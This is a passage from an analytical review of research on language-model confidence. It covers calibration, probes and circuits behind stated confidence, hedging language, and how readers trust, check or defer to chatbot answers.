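Such a gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. The imaginary model B states 90% on some answers and 40% on the rest. If it withholds every answer below 50%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.79. The gap is 0.21, larger than Kumaran's median, even though B is perfectly calibrated and has no separate readiness to answer.

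Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by removing from stated confidence whatever the token probabilities can predict. For each answer $i$, with stated confidence $c_i$ and token-probability confidence $t_i$, the remainder is

$$r_i = c_i - (\alpha + \beta\, t_i)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a linear regression. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict neither the truth nor the decision. In fact, it predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49, which is no better than chance. The reverse calculation gave a different picture. What remained of the token probabilities after removing stated confidence still predicted both, with median AUROCs of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

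This answers only part of the objection, because noise can predict a decision if the decision depends on it. Suppose a hundred answers have equally strong support, but random noise puts half of the stated confidences at 60% and half at 80%. If the model withholds every answer below 70%, the noise predicts each decision perfectly without predicting correctness at all. Kumaran points out that in several cases a lower remainder was associated with more correct answers, which pure noise would not produce. But the median of 0.49 is about what noise would give.

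The result therefore shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a factor that has little to do with whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't establish that this factor is a separate readiness signal. Whether the factor is readiness or noise, a model that states 80% instead of 60% may be more likely to stand by its answer without being more likely to be right.

Probes of the model's activations gave a similar result. Immediately after the answer, before Gemma 4 was given the choice to commit or abstain, one probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Some of this gap is expected, because the model's own computation determines its decision, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

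The gap between predicting decisions and predicting the truth also appeared in four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median gap of 0.16. But token probabilities no longer had an advantage over stated confidence, which predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. A likely reason is that a model's uncertainty is spread over its written reasoning, so by the time it writes the final answer, the probability of that answer's token is close to 100%. For these models, stated confidence may be the best score that is easy to obtain, despite its faults.

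Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence also causes a model to answer or abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an added option to decline, and steered its activations towards high or low confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The published figures imply about 20 right and 14 wrong answers per 100 questions in the first case, and 50 right and 43 wrong in the second. The steering added no information about the questions, so most of the change was in the model's willingness to answer.

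The causal effect is clear, but it is less clear that the researchers were manipulating confidence in the answer. They derived the steering direction from the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction included a tendency to decline from the start. In their statistical analysis, a shift of probability from declining to answering accounts for 67% of the effect. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain. The study also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models after controlling for token probabilities, even though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

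### Information that does not reach the number

A model's activations may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such information in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times. They then trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

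The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular in activation space, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

Perpendicular weights do not show that two signals are unrelated. If the probes have weights $u$ and $v$, and $h$ is the list of activations, their outputs vary together according to

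$$\text{Cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^\top \Sigma\, v$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary together. Suppose two activations always rise and fall by the same amount. A probe that uses only one of them has weights perpendicular to those of a probe that uses only the other, but their outputs are identical.

In an appendix, Miao and Ungar compare several directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, instead of one. The most closely related combinations of directions had correlations between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The two signals are therefore weakly related, which fits the models' poor calibration but does not support Miao and Ungar's claim that the signals are independent.

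These models also rated their confidence without an answer to evaluate, because the prompt told them to estimate their chance of solving a problem but not to solve it. This makes their results hard to compare with those from Gemma, which rated answers it had already given.

In another condition, Miao and Ungar asked the model for both a rating and a solution, and the directions for confidence and accuracy then pointed in partly opposite ways, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this the reasoning contamination effect because they think solving the problem disturbs the rating. But they asked for the rating first, and they state that they took all activations from the end of the prompt. If so, the model had not yet written any reasoning, and the change must have come from the wording of the request.

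They also used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each mathematics problem, and steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral, from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama. The improvement shows that the probe's information is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has begun to use that information itself. A developer could get the same benefit by showing users the probe's estimate.

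### Putting the right answer in place of the wrong one

If a model's stated confidence came from checking whether its answer is true, replacing a wrong answer with the right one should raise that confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in *Wired for Overconfidence*. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones.

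The preference for high numbers increased in some cases, hardly changed in others, and in others dropped so sharply that the model rated the truth lower than its own mistake. Zhao and colleagues used this last group to find the parts of the network that inflate confidence. These parts form a small circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same for different sets of questions. Disabling 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%.

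A lower rating for the right answer is not necessarily a fault. If a model's training text dates the first Pippi Longstocking book to 1954, the model should rate the correct year, 1945, as less likely. The substitution tests whether confidence is higher for correct answers, but a model can identify those only as far as its information allows. The researchers also found the circuit in cases they chose because the model favored its wrong answer over the correct one, so the circuit may contribute less to confidence in ordinary answers.

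Zhao and colleagues' control experiments, in which they substituted other answers, are more telling. They report that the circuit responded to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it was correct. They connect this with work by Seo and colleagues, who found that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer and identified this as a cause of overconfidence.

Weakening the circuit improved calibration. On PopQA, replacing the activations of its ten most important components with averages reduced Llama's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02, with a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler intervention, which only shifted the activations, gave a higher ECE (0.06) but a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger intervention therefore probably removed some of the variation in confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, much as recalibration turns the imaginary model C into A. Since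 removing the circuit brings average confidence down to the right level, the circuit could be adding a fixed amount of confidence to every answer, whatever the answer's basis.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what ten small open models learned when trained to predict their own accuracy. The models saw multiple-choice questions on science, medicine or arithmetic and learned to predict the probability they would give to the correct option. They made this prediction before answering, through a probe at the end of the network rather than as a number in the reply. On topics left out of training, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models had stated in words before this training.

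The researchers compared the trained confidence with consistency as well as with accuracy. Consistency measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

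For Qwen3.5-9B, trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model often gave high confidence to questions it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below the chance level of 25%, although its accuracy was close to zero on many questions. For arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

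The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were. When Yax and colleagues took the models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science and medicine, confidence again tracked consistency. Across all the questions, confidence was closer to consistency and further from accuracy the more a question differed from the training data. The signal for consistency also appeared earlier in training.

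Consistency can help separate guesses from memories, because a guess usually spreads the probability over several options while a firm memory concentrates it on one. It can't separate true memories from false ones. The accuracy signal can do this on familiar questions, but apparently because the model has learned how well it does on them. Neither signal requires the model to examine what supports its answer.

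This may help explain why rewarding models for calibrated confidence improves their calibration less on unfamiliar subjects, though the experiments with these rewards trained models to state their confidence in words after answering. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

### How far the studies agree

The table sets out how each study bears on the three claims.

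| Study | Correctness | Evaluation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, on how confidence forms | Supported (AUROC 0.71) | Strongly supported | Not tested |
| Kumaran | Weakly supported without reasoning (0.53 to 0.65 for verbal categories) | Supported, but the result fits the later decision better than the truth | Not tested |
| Kumaran and colleagues, on abstention | Supported, but token probabilities do better | Not tested directly | Not tested |
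| Miao and Ungar | Poor calibration before correction | Not tested, as the model rates itself before answering | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Poor calibration before correction | The rating depends on the answer, but little on its truth | Not tested |
| Yax and colleagues | Supported after training | Not tested, as the model rates itself before answering | Partly supported: guesses get lower confidence than firm answers |

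Studies differ on how much a model's activations reveal about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar found plenty of information there that stated confidence did not reflect. In Gemma 4, however, Kumaran's probe for correctness did no better than stated confidence combined with token probabilities, so there was no sign that the activations held more information than those two measures. The results may differ because the probes predicted different things. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, which depends heavily on how hard the problem is, while Kumaran's predicted whether one particular answer was right.

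The two main studies of how stated confidence arises also interpret it differently, although they have the same lead author. The paper on how confidence forms describes the information beyond token probabilities as a sophisticated self-evaluation. The later paper finds that this information predicts what the model will do, but not whether it is right. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a self-evaluation may depend on how fluent or complete an answer looks. But the later finding gives readers less reason to rely on stated confidence.

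Agreement among these six studies is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent ones would be. Kumaran is the lead or only author of three, works at Google DeepMind and drew most of the results about internal mechanisms from its Gemma models. The other three use small models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. None of the six examined the internals of a model as capable as the leading commercial systems of late 2026, whose activations are not available to outside researchers.

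### Changing the basis and nothing else

To test the basis claim directly, an experimenter would keep the question and the answer fixed and vary only the support. Suppose the question is where Astrid Lindgren was born and the answer is "Vimmerby". The context could contain an encyclopedia page that names Vimmerby, a page that names a different town, a page about Swedish railways, or no page. If stated confidence tracks the basis, it should be highest with the page that names Vimmerby, lowest with the page that names a different town, and about the same with the railway page as with no page. None of the six studies made this comparison.

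The railway page is necessary because extra text can change a confidence score even if it adds no support, as Kim and Kang's experiment showed for token probabilities. The answer has to stay fixed because a model that reads about a different town might otherwise switch to it and be justifiably confident in its new answer. Zhao and colleagues and the study of how confidence forms both used this method, placing a chosen answer in the prompt before asking for a rating.

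Even if confidence rose with the helpful page and fell with the contradictory one, it might only reflect whether the page agrees with the answer. In that case, a forged page that named Vimmerby would raise confidence as much as the encyclopedia. The experimenter would also have to vary the page's origin and reliability to find out whether confidence reflects the quality of a source.

Experiments with questions that a model has no basis for answering have had mixed results. The best models in Confidence Bench tended to state chance-level confidence on questions like the one about the kiosk in Madrid, but Mason and Anand's small models stated high confidence when they made up details about invented subjects.

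Confidence therefore dropped most clearly on questions whose wording shows that the model has no basis for an answer. The wording doesn't show when a page failed to load or when the model learned a date wrongly.

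## How confidence is put into words and what readers make of it

Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the wording how sure the model is. "PGGB stands for", "PGGB probably stands for" and "I'm not sure, but PGGB may stand for" invite different amounts of trust. Words such as "definitely" and "probably" are called epistemic markers, and those that weaken a claim are called hedges.

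Wording is faithful if it sounds as certain as the model's measured confidence. Calibration compares that confidence with how often the model is right. The imaginary model B gives 90% confidence to 60 answers and 40% to the other 40, and is right that often in each group, so it is well calibrated. The imaginary model C gives 95% to every answer and is right on 70%, so it is poorly calibrated even if its wording faithfully conveys 95% confidence.

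| | Wording matches the confidence | Wording doesn't match the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is calibrated | B writes "almost certainly" in the 60 answers and "possibly" in the 40 | B states all 100 answers flatly, or puts "I think" before each one |
| Confidence is not calibrated | C writes "almost certainly" in all 100 answers | C writes "probably" in all 100 answers |

A reader can tell which answers to check only in the top left case. In the bottom right case, C's "probably" is unfaithful to its own confidence of 95%, but it fairly describes a model that is right 70% of the time. Wording that matched C's confidence would mislead readers more.

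### The argument of "The Polite Liar"

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that a calibrated model can still mislead its users. In one example, a model has 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, but it words every response as "The answer is X". Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users never see the probabilities, and anyone who believes every answer is wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling attributes the problem to training on human preferences and proposes graduated wording, with flat statements above 90% confidence, qualifiers between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%.

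Researchers calculate calibration error from confidence scores, so B's error is zero whether it hedges its 40 doubtful answers or states them flatly. If it stated everything flatly, it would also claim as much asserter authority for a guess as for a well-supported fact.

DeVilling goes too far in concluding that the solution is training for humility in communication rather than better calibration metrics, because wording that matches a model's confidence misleads readers when that confidence is poorly calibrated. If C learned to match its wording to its confidence, it would write "almost certainly" in its 30 wrong answers.

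In another of the essay's examples, a model has 40% confidence that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations, 30% that climate change did and 20% that it was a systems collapse, but it names only the Sea Peoples. DeVilling calls this confidence well calibrated, but the percentages can't be checked because historians still dispute the cause. They may only reflect how often texts mention each theory. DeVilling recommends telling the student that historians disagree, which is a fact about the subject that a model could report without measuring its own uncertainty.

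The essay has no data of its own. Its argument depends on two factual claims: that chatbots sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong, and that readers take an unhedged statement as a sign of reliability.

### Everyday answers

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026 and covers 22 questions, some simple and others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers assessed the answers for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

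*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, from the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, describes some of the chatbots' mistakes. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) and said 2022 on others. Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August.

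The first of these errors came from outdated information and the last from a mistake in step-by-step reasoning. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. Someone who asked about football only once, on a day when the answer was wrong, couldn't have noticed that the answer would change.

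Hedges would not have fixed all of the problems. Full Fact found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a document is required in England but not in Scotland, "You probably need this document" doesn't help a reader in Scotland, who needs to be told where the rule applies.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots give wrong answers in general, and Morris's remark about the tone of the answers is not a measurement. To compare tone with accuracy, researchers have to measure how sure a text sounds.

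### Measuring how sure a text sounds

One way to measure how certain an answer sounds is to have people rate it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely use epistemic markers unless prompted to, so each prompt included ten sample answers, five certain and five uncertain. Three annotators per language sorted GPT-4o's answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty, and classifiers trained on their judgements sorted the answers of two Llama 3.1 models.

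The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about whether an answer was moderate or strong. Any assertiveness score is therefore an average over readers who interpret the same sentence differently.

GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its answers in Mandarin and 42% of those in English. Of these strongly worded answers, 18% were wrong in Mandarin and 11% in English. Multiplying these rates gives about 14 strongly worded errors per 100 answers in Mandarin and about 5 in English. Some of the difference comes from accuracy, since GPT-4o got 76% of the questions right in Mandarin and 81% in English.

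GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate than its other answers. The two Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of wording, and 39% of the larger model's strongly worded answers were wrong. All three models date from 2024, and the sample answers in the prompts probably affected how often they used each kind of wording.

### What "probably" means to a model

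A model might use hedges differently from people but in a consistent way. If "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence, a regular user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each marker $E$, they averaged the model's confidence over the $S$ sentences that contained it:

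$$\text{marker confidence}(E) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s)$$

The confidence in a sentence, $\text{conf}(s)$, is the share of further sampled responses that don't contradict it. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 70% and 50%, its marker confidence is 70%.

Within one set of questions, these averages predicted a model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the averages came from a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. In all 13 models, the same marker tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate, though the link was weak in some. "Probably" therefore tends to go with higher confidence on subjects that are easier for the model, and readers may not know which subjects those are.

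Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across sets. But Liu and Cohan also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and much of the agreement came from that marker. Without it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

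Small prediction errors can make a model's vocabulary look more informative than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but the confidence levels of its markers were also among the closest together, and their ranking was the least stable. If "certainly" and "perhaps" both go with about 90% confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers can't use the words to tell which answers the model is more confident in.

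### Rewriting the answer to match its confidence

If models don't choose suitable hedges themselves, other software can choose for them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a method that works in four steps:

1. Estimate how sure the answer sounds. The method can also start from token probabilities or the agreement among samples.
2. Correct this figure with Platt scaling.
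3. Find phrases that convey the corrected figure in a prepared list.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of these phrases.

A flat statement that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" might sound 95% certain. If such answers are right only 30% of the time, a version rewritten to match that accuracy might begin "It's possible that". Because readers interpret the same phrase differently, Yeh and colleagues represent each phrase as a Beta distribution over perceived probabilities, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean is the typical interpretation, and a larger sum $\alpha + \beta$ means closer agreement among readers.

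In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58% and a measure that Yeh and colleagues call faithfulness by up to 66%. Both of these figures are for questions like those used to fit the correction. Language models judged how sure each phrase sounded, so the results don't show how people would understand the rewritten answers.

Faithfulness has an unusual meaning here. The measure doesn't compare wording with the model's confidence. It estimates how far readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning whether the answer was right:

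$$\text{divergence} = (\alpha + \beta) \cdot \text{KL}(\text{revised belief} \,\|\, \text{original belief})$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and lower values count as more faithful. But the measure rewards understatement. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and $\alpha + \beta = 10$, the expected divergence is 0.46 when the wording conveys 80% and 0.38 when it conveys 70%, so the less accurate wording scores better. The Brier score would favour 80%. The method avoids this problem because Platt scaling fits the confidence to the outcomes, but training a model directly on the divergence would teach it to hedge too much.

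Recalibration that starts from how confident answers sound can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all sound equally confident.

### How readers respond to the wording

To find out how readers respond, Rathi and colleagues told bilingual participants that they would be working with an AI agent on trivia questions. Each participant saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, in English and another language, with only the beginning of a response, such as "I think it's…". The participant then chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. Because the answer was hidden, participants could base their choice only on the wording and the question.

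Participants relied too often on strongly worded responses in every language. They were also significantly more likely to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may seem to them more like politeness than doubt. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, using weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. Counting hedges would overstate how safe those answers are, because readers' tendency to discount hedges largely cancels the added safety.

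Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on responses without any marker even more than on those marked as certain. This supports DeVilling's second claim. A chatbot can win too much trust with an ordinary statement, without writing "I'm absolutely sure."

Hedges make readers more cautious. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's responses contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often.

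Getting readers to accept fewer of a model's answers is an improvement only if the additional answers they reject are mostly wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of influencing reliance in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Highlighting the uncertain parts of the output made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. Readers who rejected all 40 of B's hedged answers would discard 16 correct ones. Looking the answers up instead would take time but let them keep those 16.

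### A label or percentage beside the answer

The largest of these experiments tested confidence indicators outside the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each of a question and an answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a label or speech bubble reading high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, or source icons, either alone or with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

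Participants were poor at spotting errors. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one, and the wrong plant advice was to water a snake plant every day. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Because the ratings varied so widely, that difference gives an AUROC of only about 0.55.

Confidence indicators affected participants' ratings about as much as whether the answers were correct. Participants rated answers 3.77 when they were shown with high confidence and 3.62 when they were shown with low confidence. The indicators changed ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, as one would expect, because the researchers had assigned them without regard to correctness. The experiment therefore measures how much an indicator changes people's ratings, but not whether a well-calibrated one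 would help them. Even if high confidence had appeared on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one, effects of this size would have raised the readers' AUROC only to about 0.59.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of confidence indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust, but correctness had a very large effect. This is a weak argument against showing confidence, because people need an estimate only while they don't know whether an answer is right.

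Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 points after low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, because a confident error breaks an expectation that the indicator created. Trust in answers marked with high confidence also started higher and so had further to fall, which may explain part of the difference.

Percentages received the lowest initial trust, significantly less than labels did. Lower trust was not necessarily a fault, since many of the answers were wrong. In separate interviews with eight young users, most preferred percentages to labels, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer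 and she didn't need to, so she might not check an answer marked 85%, even though that figure should prompt a check.

Static screenshots may understate how much a confidence indicator can affect readers. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, and each saw only one answer, so someone shown a rating of 85% could not compare it with one of 30%.

### When showing confidence helps

People may need to see how earlier answers turned out before they can use a confidence figure well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or mixed. In the first, participants received feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the different assistants diverged as the feedback accumulated. In the second, 128 psychology students received no feedback, and their reliance did not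 change systematically over the conversations. The less confident participants were in their own initial answer, the more easily the assistant persuaded them.

Chatbot users often don't learn whether an answer was right. Someone who reads that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" may never find out that this is wrong. By contrast, a radiologist who learns the final diagnosis for hundreds of scans can see how often diagnoses given 60% confidence turn out to be right, and adjust her reliance on the system. Warren and colleagues cite studies from before the current chatbots in which numerical confidence improved people's performance and helped them match their trust to a system's reliability.

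Showing confidence is therefore most likely to help people who make many similar decisions, learn the outcomes and can check doubtful cases. The confidence also has to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For a layperson with a single question, the evidence suggests that high confidence makes them slightly more likely to accept the answer and low confidence slightly less. They would probably get more from an instruction, such as "Check this dose with a pharmacist", than from a percentage that could mean several things.

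Warnings are most needed where the stakes are high. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot to rate its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. More people looked for other information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave.

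### What a source adds

Readers can check a source, but they can't check what a confidence figure is based on. If an answer about asylum support links to a government page, the reader can see the amount, the date and the part of the country it applies to. TRT Haber reports that Gemini and Claude gave an outdated payment of £8.86 a week; the payment had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A reader could have caught the error from such a page, while a confidence figure of 70% would have suggested that something might be wrong without showing what it was.

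This advantage depends on the reader opening the page. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports an experiment in which a chatbot's answers came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Trust was higher when citations were present, even random ones, and lower among participants who checked them. Like a confident tone, an unopened citation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the source supports it.

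Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people to study explanations, sources and inconsistencies. According to Warren and colleagues, sources made people more confident in their own responses, and people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the system, though some still accepted wrong answers.

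Answers that look well sourced can mislead too. In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the startup Forum AI says that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers to more than 3,100 questions, so its finding needs independent confirmation. But the earlier results from HalluHard suggest the same problem, since models with web search still cited real sources that didn't support their claims.

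The users Warren and colleagues interviewed said they often wouldn't open a link, especially when in a hurry. They preferred to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim. Quoting the passage makes checking faster, though the reader still has to trust that the quotation is genuine and the source is good. A confidence figure could show readers which passages to read first.

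## Whether calibrated confidence justifies trust in a single answer

A reader who can't open a source, or won't, has only the answer and perhaps a number. Suppose a model names a starting dose for a drug with 90% confidence, and suppose the model is calibrated. The case for believing the answer goes like this:

1. A source deserves belief in proportion to its reliability on the matter in question.
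2. Calibrated confidence gives that reliability for each answer.
3. The reader receives the confidence and understands it.
4. So the reader may believe the answer to that degree.

In this argument, the answer is evidence rather than an assurance, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being accountable for the statement. It also doesn't settle whether to take the drug, which depends on the consequences of a mistake.

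### How far to follow a more reliable source

Premise 1 leaves out the reader's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace those reasons, not be added to them, a view called preemptionism. As Jäger formulates it for degrees of belief, the reader adopts the authority's degree of belief and stops relying on any other reason. With a calibrated model, the reader would adopt the model's 90% confidence.

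Zagzebski's main support for this is the track-record argument, which goes back to Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a reader gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the model will be right on 36 of those. A reader who always adopts the model's answer gets 90 right. A reader who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets about 75. To do better than 90, the reader would have to recognise the six questions on which they are right and the model is wrong, and a reader who could do that would not be less reliable than the model on those questions.

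Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, gives a version for degrees of belief. If an authority is 78% sure and the reader's own reasons point the other way, weighing the two produces a figure below 78%, which by hypothesis is less accurate. If 78% is the right figure, a reader who settles on 60% adds 0.18², or about 0.03, to their expected Brier penalty.

But 78% may not be the right figure for this reader. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Lange all defend a total-evidence view, on which the authority's opinion is a weighty reason that the reader combines with any others. Suppose a model is 78% sure that a village pharmacy opens on Sundays, but the reader remembers finding it dark last Sunday. If finding it dark is four times as likely when the pharmacy doesn't open on Sundays as when it does, odds of 78 to 22 become 19.5 to 22, and the reader should be about 47% sure that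 it opens. Adopting the model's 78% would mean ignoring a good reason that the model didn't have.

Reasons on the same side count too. Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with a good independent reason can support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. Preemptionists reply that this counts the same evidence twice, since the authority has probably considered the reader's reason already. Jäger doubts that the charge can be made precise, because the fact that an authority believes something partly for a reason is not identical with that reason. That is true, but two different facts can still overlap as evidence. For a calibrated model, the test is whether the following holds, where $r$ is the reader's reason:

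$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = 0.78,\ r) = 0.78$$

If it does, the model's figure already reflects everything that $r$ indicates, and the reader can ignore $r$ without losing accuracy. That may be so if the reader and the model rely on the same encyclopedia entry, but it isn't so for the dark pharmacy.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann propose a way to keep preemption in cases like the pharmacy. They imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They argue that the layperson may rely on what they saw, because a question that a layperson can settle just as well by looking no longer belongs to the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority over a layperson who did see the comet, which would be odd, since the prediction was correct.

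How much the reader's own knowledge can add depends on the subject. Popowicz contrasts a non-physicist who consults Peter Higgs about physics with a patient who consults a doctor. The non-physicist has probably observed nothing relevant to quarks, whereas the patient directly experiences symptoms that the doctor may not know about. A model's 90% confidence likewise needs less adjustment when the question is about subatomic particles than when it is about the user's own headache.

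A confidence score that varies also changes the track-record argument. The imaginary model B is right on 54 of the 60 answers to which it gives 90%, and on 16 of the 40 to which it gives 40%. Suppose a reader working alone would get 60% of each group right. They would get 70 answers right by following B throughout, but 78 by following B on the 60 and their own judgement on the 40. A preemptionist can accept this by denying that B is an authority on the 40, but the reader then has to know how reliable their own judgement is.

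Arnon Keren defends preemption differently, by appeal to trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that someone who still weighs their own reasons hasn't done so. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a hearer can partly lower their guard. A calibrated percentage suits this graded trust well. Premise 1 therefore holds if it sets a starting point, so that the reader begins with the source's reliability and moves away from it only for evidence the source lacked.

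### When to withhold deference

Lange thinks preemption is especially tempting with AI systems, because users who know of a system's success may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. His alternative is for the user to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions. A confidence score could help with some of them:

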